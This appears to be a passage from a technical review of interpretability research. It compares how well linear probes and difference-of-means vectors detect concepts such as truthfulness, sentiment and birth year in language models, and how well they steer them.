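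In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the difference of means, the AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest at values of λ between 10τ and 316τ. To allow for noise, Sadeghi and Becker also compared the ranges of λ within one standard error of each peak. The detection and steering ranges did not overlap in any of the six cases.

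For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. No intermediate direction was clearly better than the difference of means, and the largest gain, in Qwen, was just under 10%. These results fit the theory of filters and patterns and agree with Marks and Tegmark's result that the difference of means influences truth judgements more than a probe does.

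Sentiment fits the pattern less well. The best probe already steered about as strongly as the difference of means, at 99% to 111% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker also chose an intermediate direction using one part of the test data, and on the other part it had 27% to 56% more effect than the difference of means.

Gemma is the most extreme case: its difference of means has an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet steering along it works. Most of the vector's length lies along directions that do not separate the classes. Discarding directions with poor AUROCs would have ruled out a usable steering vector.

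### Does only the part along Δμ matter?

Sadeghi and Becker turn the theory into a prediction with numbers. If the model responds only to the component of the step along Δμ, a direction's effect relative to that of the difference of means should be

(a_λ / a_Δμ) cos(w_λ, Δμ)

where a_λ and a_Δμ are the strengths at which each direction reaches the fixed side effect. The ratio matters because a direction that disturbs neutral text less can take a longer step. Near the probe end, the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the step can be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, so the prediction is a weak effect.

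For truthfulness in Llama, the predicted ratios at τ, 10τ and 100τ are 0.38, 0.74 and 0.96, and the measured ratios are 0.21, 0.74 and 1.00. The predicted location of the steering peak is also roughly right in all six cases. The correlation between the predicted and measured curves is at least 0.91, but this is a lenient test because both curves mostly rise along the path.

The theory underestimates some of the measured ratios. For sentiment in Qwen at 100τ, it predicts 1.19, but the measured ratio is 1.51. The predicted gain comes entirely from the longer step, and the rest of the measured gain must come from a part of the vector perpendicular to Δμ. In Gemma, the prediction is always too low. For truthfulness at 10τ, it is 0.53, about half the measured 1.07. We would expect this if much of Gemma's Δμ contributes to neither detection nor steering.

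### The size of the gain depends on the texts

The sentiment experiment has a flaw that could favour intermediate directions. Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the first 120 words of each review, but steered on prompts that contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. The difference of means of the longer texts may not be the right pattern for the shorter ones. They therefore repeated the experiment, estimating the sentiment directions from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they matched the texts by removing an instruction that only the steering prompts had contained.

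The table gives each effect as a multiple of the effect of the difference of means. The "best intermediate" direction is the one that steered best on the first part of the test data, and its effect was measured on the second part.

| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best intermediate, original texts | Best intermediate, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
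| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the gain for sentiment disappears in Llama and Gemma and shrinks to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ now steers sentiment much worse than the difference of means does, as it did for truthfulness. In Llama, the gain seems to disappear mainly because the difference of means improved. It shifted the log-odds by 1.04 with half the side effect that previously came with a shift of 0.85. In Qwen, the effect of the difference of means fell, so this explanation does not apply there.

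Truthfulness in Gemma shows the opposite pattern, but its ratio of 1.87 is misleading. The ratio is inflated because its denominator, the effect of the difference of means, dropped from 0.56 to 0.19 without the instruction. In all six matched cases, the part of the path that worked best for steering was still closer to the difference of means than the part that worked best for detection.

The same order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In the exception, an early layer of Llama, the difference of means did not steer truthfulness at all. These 60 results are not independent, since they share three models and two datasets. The sentiment gain also appeared at every layer where the difference of means had an effect, but this check used the original, unmatched texts and so has the same flaw. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction was clearly better at only some layers.

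Rotating the activation instead of adding to it gave similar results in the four cases where rotation could reach the fixed side effect. The experiments give good reason to expect that the best steering direction is closer to the difference of means than the best probe is, but they don't support a particular λ for a new concept.

These results don't cover trained logistic probes, but a stronger penalty moves those towards the difference of means too. A researcher who chooses the penalty by AUROC will therefore probably get a worse direction for steering than a stronger penalty would give.

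The steering measures above are changes in probability, which may leave the model's answer the same. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also examined generated answers to 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, steering the models towards saying "I don't know". The direction separates questions for which none of six answers was correct from those with at least one correct answer. In Llama, the difference of means raised the abstention rate by 44 percentage points on errors that the model did not repeat consistently, compared with 32 points for the best probe. The two were practically equal in the other models, at 30 and 28 points in Qwen and 18 points each in Gemma. The advantage of the difference of means is thus less general for this concept than for truthfulness.

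### Carrying a direction into another model

A direction from one model has no meaning in another, because their activations have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker connect the models with a linear map fitted on 12,800 neutral texts:

h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + constant

They fit a second map, M_BA, in the opposite direction. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map's constant term cancels. If activations in model A move by δ, the corresponding activations in model B move by M_AB δ.

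A probe needs a different rule, because its job is to give the same text the same score in both models. Substituting the reverse map into the score gives

w·h_A ≈ w·(M_BA h_B) + constant = (M_BAᵀ w)·h_B + constant

so the right probe for model B is M_BAᵀ w. Suppose that model B is a copy of the two-dimensional example with its second coordinate multiplied by 10. A displacement of 1 in that coordinate becomes 10, but a probe's weight on it has to shrink to a tenth. The LDA direction (5, −2) should therefore become (5, −0.2). Under the rule for steering vectors it would become (5, −20), and its AUROC would fall from 0.999 to about 0.51.

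The results for Gemma were similar. When Sadeghi and Becker used the rule for probes, probes transferred from Llama and Qwen kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe, but they kept at most 17% with the rule for steering vectors. Gemma's difference of means had 62% to 81% of the effect of Llama's and Qwen's own when transferred to those models with the rule for steering vectors, and almost no effect with the rule for probes.

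Three models give six ordered pairs, which makes twelve comparisons across two concepts. With each rule applied correctly, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's margin over an AUROC of 0.5. The transferred difference of means had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own difference of means, and this share was lower than the probe's in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance, counting a share of at least 80% as strong transfer and one below 50% as weak. By these criteria, nine of the twelve pairs were inconclusive. Only the probe transferred strongly in one pair, and both directions did in two others. The results therefore don't establish that models agree more on how to detect a concept than on how to change it.

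Some of the difference arises because AUROC flattens near its maximum. The probes kept 65% to 79% of d′, still more than the steering share in nine pairs, including all six for truthfulness. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so some of the lost steering effect may come from a poor map rather than a difference between the models. The PopQA direction gives a clearer result, since its probes kept 82% to 92% of d′ while the transferred steering vectors had 30% to 79% of the target's effect.

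The sentiment vectors transferred from Llama and Qwen are also evidence against the idea that only the component along Δμ matters. Their cosines with Gemma's difference of means were −0.17 and −0.02. If only that component mattered, they would have had no effect on Gemma or the wrong one, yet they steered it about 70% as strongly as its own vector did. Once mapped into Gemma, intermediate directions from Llama and Qwen matched better, reaching cosines of 0.50 and 0.64 with the corresponding directions on Gemma's path. Gemma's difference of means is probably a poor estimate of the direction that changes sentiment, because so much of it is unrelated to sentiment.

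A base model and a successor trained from it share coordinates, so no map between them is needed. Tsatsos's probes, applied unchanged to such successors, also held up on OR-Bench, a set of requests from other sources, with AUROC changes between −0.015 and +0.053. Tsatsos found that in the distilled models, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", generally rotated about as much as the harmfulness direction, so the rotation doesn't indicate that training changed the representation of harmfulness in particular. He did not steer the models, so his results cannot show whether steering vectors transfer as well as probes do.

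### Past the difference of means

The path from LDA to the difference of means can continue to PCA. Fel and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, show this with a method from 1990 called continuum regression. For a unit vector v, let R² be the squared correlation between the score and the concept's label, and let V be the variance of the score. Continuum regression maximises

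J(v) = R² V^γ

where γ sets how much the variance counts. At γ = 0 only prediction matters, and the answer is LDA. When γ is very large, only variance matters, and the answer is PCA. For balanced classes,

R² = (v·Δμ)² / 4V

so at γ = 1 the variance cancels and J is (v·Δμ)²/4, which is largest along Δμ. The difference of means is therefore the direction for which prediction and variance count equally.

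The part of this path between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is the same as Sadeghi and Becker's. Setting the derivative of J to zero, with the length of v fixed, gives a direction proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, with

λ = γV / (1 − γ)

As γ approaches 1, λ goes to infinity. Values of γ above 1 would need a negative λ, which Sadeghi and Becker did not try.

Fel and colleagues tested the longer path on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which a classifier can use the background (land or water) as a shortcut for identifying the kind of bird. They computed a direction for the background for several values of γ up to 3, then trained classifiers on fixed image features with a penalty for relying on that direction. If a classifier would otherwise use the direction, the penalty should make it rely on the bird instead. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier performed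 worst.

At γ = 0, this accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, both below the result with a logistic probe. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell as the direction turned towards the first principal component. Near γ = 1.5, the nonlinear classifier gained about 1.5 points over the difference of means, while the linear one gained nothing. Fel and colleagues suggest that the LDA direction lies mostly along coordinates that vary little, so a classifier penalised for using it can still use the background through the other coordinates.

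This is a different kind of intervention from steering, and the result comes from one image dataset. But as in the language-model results, the best detector is a poor direction for controlling what a model does. The result also suggests that the difference of means is one of many directions that work about equally well, and it has the practical advantage of not requiring a choice of γ or λ.

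## Probes that predict well and barely move the model

Even the best detectors in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments usually steered the model at least a fifth as strongly as the difference of means, but a probe fitted without a weight penalty may not steer it at all. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain why in *Pretty Linear Liars* and demonstrate it in two models. The difference of means avoids this failure but has others.

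### Why directions that hardly vary get large weights

The probes in this study predict a number, such as a year of birth, so they use linear regression instead of logistic regression. After centring the activations h and the target f, ridge regression finds the weights w that minimise

Σⱼ (w·hⱼ − fⱼ)² + λ‖w‖²

where j runs over the n examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares (OLS).

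The solution is easiest to see along the principal components of the activations. The coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so the cross terms cancel and each component has its own small problem. If z is the coordinate along one component, its weight w minimises Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw². Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. A component that has nothing to do with the target still has a small covariance with it in any finite sample, typically σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of z and f. Dividing by σ_z² gives a typical OLS weight of

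σ_f / (σ_z √n)

which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks. With a penalty, the divisor cannot fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks along with σ_z.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has variance 1. A useful component with variance 4 and a correlation of 0.2 with the target has a covariance of 0.4, so its OLS weight is 0.1. A useless component with variance 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 0.11, slightly more than the useful one. With a ridge penalty of λ = 10,000, the weights become 0.076 and 0.0009.

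The useless component hardly affects the OLS prediction, because a weight of 0.11 on a coordinate with standard deviation 0.1 changes the score by only about 0.01. But it contributes as much to the probe's direction as the useful component does, and an activation space may have thousands of components like it.

As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a binary label, the covariances are proportional to Δμ, so ridge regression follows the same path from LDA to the difference of means as in the previous section.

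### Swapping birth years

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". All the people were born between 1900 and 1999, so the next token gives the decade. They recorded the layer-8 activation at the last token of the name and fitted probes to the true birth year, scaled to variance 1.

To test a direction v of length one, they take two people, a base and a source, and replace the base activation's component along v with the source's:

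h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. The expected decade is the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the base was born in the 1920s and the source in the 1980s, a perfect swap would move the expected decade from about 2 to 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the expected decade and the source's decade.

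For comparison, Emneby and colleagues also trained a direction by gradient descent on the intervention loss itself, a method called distributed alignment search (DAS).

| Direction | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Best ridge probe (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
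| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The OLS probe predicts birth years best, but swapping along it gives a loss of 13.7, the same as making no swap. The best ridge probe comes close to DAS. Its similarity to the DAS direction is informative because the researchers fitted each ridge probe only to predict birth years, and used intervention results only to choose among about a dozen values of λ.

Emneby and colleagues acknowledge that even the better directions give only partial control. The typical error falls from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with DAS. If births were spread evenly over the century, always answering with the average decade would give a squared-error loss of 8.25, not much worse than the ridge probe's 7.1.

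A typical swap along the ridge direction also moves the activation about 13 times as far as one along the OLS direction, because activations vary so little along the OLS direction. The researchers searched the 100 components with the largest OLS weights for a better direction and found none that worked, but swaps along those components are probably short as well. The test therefore shows that the OLS direction has no effect over the range in which activations naturally vary. Steering often pushes activations beyond that range, which the test doesn't cover.

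A very large penalty also made the probe worse. The top principal component has a variance of 25,570, so chance alone would typically give it a covariance of about 1.8 with birth year, more than four times that of the useful component in the example above. The best ridge probe still gives this component little weight because it divides the covariance by the variance. A much larger λ removes the effect of that division, which may be why the probe's direction eventually moved away from the DAS direction again. The difference of means has the same weakness because it is the limit of the ridge probe's direction as λ grows.

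### When held-out data doesn't help

In Llama, the OLS probe predicts much less accurately for people it wasn't fitted on. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of the data, the OLS probe's loss was 0.05 on those examples and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

Overfitting seems to be only part of the story, though. For least squares with d dimensions and n roughly Gaussian examples, the expected losses are approximately

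training loss = s(1 − d/n), held-out loss = s/(1 − d/n)

where s is the loss of the best possible linear probe. The OLS loss of 0.067 on all 8,000 examples implies that s is about 0.14. With 6,400 training examples and 4,096 dimensions, the formulas then give 0.05 and 0.38, exactly as reported. So with unlimited data, a linear probe should reach about 0.14, half the ridge probe's loss. The directions that the ridge penalty suppresses therefore probably contain real information about birth year as well as noise.

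In the second model, the inert probe predicts best even on new data. This model is a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations, trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, it has to track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities are the probe's target, and the correct output for any setting of them can be calculated exactly.

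Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. The OLS probe's prediction loss was about 40 times lower than the best ridge probe's, but its intervention loss was 0.214, compared with 0.002 for both the ridge probe and DAS. When the researchers held out some sequences, the OLS probe still had the lower prediction loss on them, 0.0004 compared with 0.005, but had almost no effect on the output. Anyone choosing the penalty by held-out prediction loss would therefore have picked the OLS probe.

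Testing on held-out data only reveals covariances that are specific to the training sample. A low-variance direction can have a small covariance with the target that recurs in every sample, even if the rest of the network doesn't use that direction.

The example is somewhat artificial, because a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. This variance is probably rounding error, since the researchers recorded activations after a normalisation step that usually leaves one direction constant. Many least-squares programs would discard such a component. However, the problem does not seem to depend on it alone, because a DAS search over the seven heaviest components also found no direction that worked.

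The theory shows that OLS is prone to this failure, but not that ridge regression finds directions the model uses. It also covers only continuous targets, whereas most concept probes are logistic. The evidence from language models comes from one model in a workshop paper. The researchers' advice to choose the penalty by its effect on the output is sensible, but following it requires running interventions.

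### Restricting a probe to directions that affect the output

Another approach is to measure which directions affect the output and restrict the probe to those directions. Shafran and Geva (2026) call the result a causal probe in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. The idea comes from a formula for the effect of a small step.

Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and let r be a vector with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for all others. For refusal, the tokens might include "cannot" and "won't". A small step v in the activation changes the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives. The probability of token i then changes by approximately pᵢ times the amount by which its entry in Jv exceeds the average under p. Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives a covariance, which splits into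 three factors:

change in concept probability ≈ Cov_p(r, Jv) = sd_p(Jv) × sd_p(r) × corr_p(r, Jv)

The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the step affects the output. The second, responsiveness, depends only on the context and equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5 but only 0.03 when P is 0.001. The third, alignment, measures whether the step favours the concept's tokens over others.

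Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 dimensions, or about 1% of the activation space. At equal length, the difference of means had 26% more capacity than linear probes.

To train a causal probe, Shafran and Geva find the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for a concept and project the probe back onto them after every training step. This lowered the median detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. The median gain in steering score was 118% in Gemma-2-9B, 57% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% in Mistral-7B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. The causal probes often steered about as well as the difference of means. The standard probes, which they based on AxBench's, steered much worse than the difference of means, as AxBench had also found.

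The result supports the view that ordinary probes put much of their weight on directions where it has no effect. The evidence that capacity explains the gain is weaker, because the restriction also cuts the number of dimensions by more than 95%, which by itself limits overfitting. Testing probes restricted to 128 random or high-variance directions would show how much of the gain comes from capacity.

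High capacity doesn't guarantee that a direction promotes the right concept. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that best promotes each concept in each of several contexts. In most of the models, the directions for one concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.2 across contexts. When a direction was used in another context, it kept at most 40% of the alignment of that context's best direction, and less than 10% in early layers.

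This also affects the difference of means, because that method adds the same vector everywhere. Across 16,000 web texts, its effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, adding the vector could make the concept it represents less likely.

### Detecting invented places and then describing them

A difference of means can separate two classes perfectly and still change behaviour in the wrong direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B-it with questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. The difference of means between 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding this direction should have marked a question as being about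 something invented, but it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

Galeone and colleagues think this is because the direction captures differences in prompt structure. They compared it with a refusal direction, built from the output weights of words such as "cannot" minus those of words such as "Yes", and found that the two are nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.06). They also found that the last layer mostly tends to repeat the name in the question. For Norlandia, it gives the fragment "Nor" a probability of about 99%.

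A simpler explanation may be that the labels describe the question rather than the model's response. Gemma usually fabricates when asked about invented things, so the average activation for those questions also reflects its tendency to fabricate. Adding the difference of means would then strengthen that tendency along with the signal that the subject is invented. Sadeghi and Becker instead labeled PopQA questions by whether the model could answer them correctly, and their difference of means did increase "I don't know" answers in three larger models.

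Galeone and colleagues use a second behaviour to show that the low cosine doesn't itself explain the failure. When asked for data in the JSON format, Gemma always wrapped it in code-block markers. A direction built from the output weights of the two possible opening tokens removed the markers every time. The difference of means between activations with and without the markers was nearly perpendicular to this direction too, although the behaviour is easy to steer. A large angle to a known steering direction therefore doesn't settle whether a direction will steer the model, though a small angle would be encouraging.

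They also built a detection direction from output weights by contrasting words such as "Unfortunately" with words such as "Paris". Its cosine with the refusal direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, which they interpret as a consistent property of language models. However, the two word lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", though they have opposite signs for "It". If the output weights of different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

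Unlike the difference of means, the direction built from words reduced fabrication, from about 70% to 40%. Rotating it 15° towards refusal raised refusals of plausible-sounding invented questions from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The rotation's contribution is unclear, because in a pilot with 20 invented questions the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

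### Concepts that the output layer cannot decode

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* looks for the cause in the model's output layer. It applies that layer to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and records how often the correct answer ranks first. It then adds the difference of means and measures the rise in the probability of a target answer. Each concept has two possible one-word answers, such as Europe and Asia. The table shows five of the 24 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, with the best layer for each measure.

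| Concept | Logit-lens accuracy | Largest rise in target probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe or Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| Metal or wood | 0.38 | 0.167 |
| Even or odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Positive or negative | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| Dangerous or safe | 0.00 | 0.001 |

Across concepts, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and one other model.

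The link makes sense if the output layer is roughly linear. Adding a vector d to an activation then changes the output by about what the output layer produces from d alone, so steering works if d decodes to the target word. For Europe or Asia, the target ranked third among the words that the difference of means promotes. The direction for even or odd separates even from odd numbers in the activations, but it does not promote the word "odd", which ranked about 15,000th out of 256,000.

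In five broader groups of tasks, a logistic probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma, including layers where adding the difference of means had little effect. For completing sequences such as days or months, adding it at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. For arithmetic, the layer where the probe was most accurate was nearly as good as the best one, raising the probability by 0.113 compared with 0.130.

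The probe's accuracy may also be less impressive than it seems. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer. If the probe's task was to separate these from the rest, always guessing "other" would be right 98% of the time. An AUROC would have been more informative.

The logit lens suits concepts that the model expresses in a single word, and in these tests it found nothing until roughly the last quarter of the layers. Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness and sentiment a little under halfway through their models, so a low score at a middle layer does not mean that steering there will fail for every kind of concept. In the same study's test of refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, however, the refusal direction steered better at layers where it better separated harmful from harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.945 across layers.

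### Vectors that work on average but not for every prompt

Steering that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests the difference of means in Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality, such as whether the model would take $10 now or $100 in a week. For each question, the study measures whether steering raises the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour relative to that of the other answer. Steering did so on average, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

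Two properties of the training activations predict which behaviours steer well. One is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference, which measures how closely the pairs agree on a direction. The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the mean difference, measured by d′. They separated fully for the behaviours that steered best and overlapped heavily for those that steered worst. AUROC and two measures of distribution overlap gave similar results to d′.

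LDA and a logistic probe separated the two classes almost completely, even for a behaviour that steered poorly. On its own, this separation is little evidence about the behaviour, because the study fitted and scored both methods on the same 1,000 activations, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. Separation along the LDA direction was not significantly correlated with separation along the difference of means.

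A researcher who wants to know whether a difference of means will steer a model should therefore check how well that direction separates the classes, not how well the best probe does. Poor separation is a warning but doesn't rule out steering. In Sadeghi and Becker's work, Gemma's difference of means steered sentiment despite separating the classes poorly.

The study suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates a behaviour badly. Shafran and Geva studied newer models and found that the best direction changes with context, which fits this explanation. If the pairs in a dataset point in many directions, their mean direction may be wrong for a large share of the prompts.

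Making the pairs more consistent did not solve the problem. The study tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions or examples of the behaviour made the differences within pairs much more consistent, so ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector. But no prompt type steered clearly better than the others, and between 29% and 43% of questions still moved the wrong way. The added text may itself explain the consistency. Every positive prompt for a behaviour contained one instruction and every negative prompt contained another, so the difference between the two texts would appear in every pair, even if it had little to do with how the model answers.
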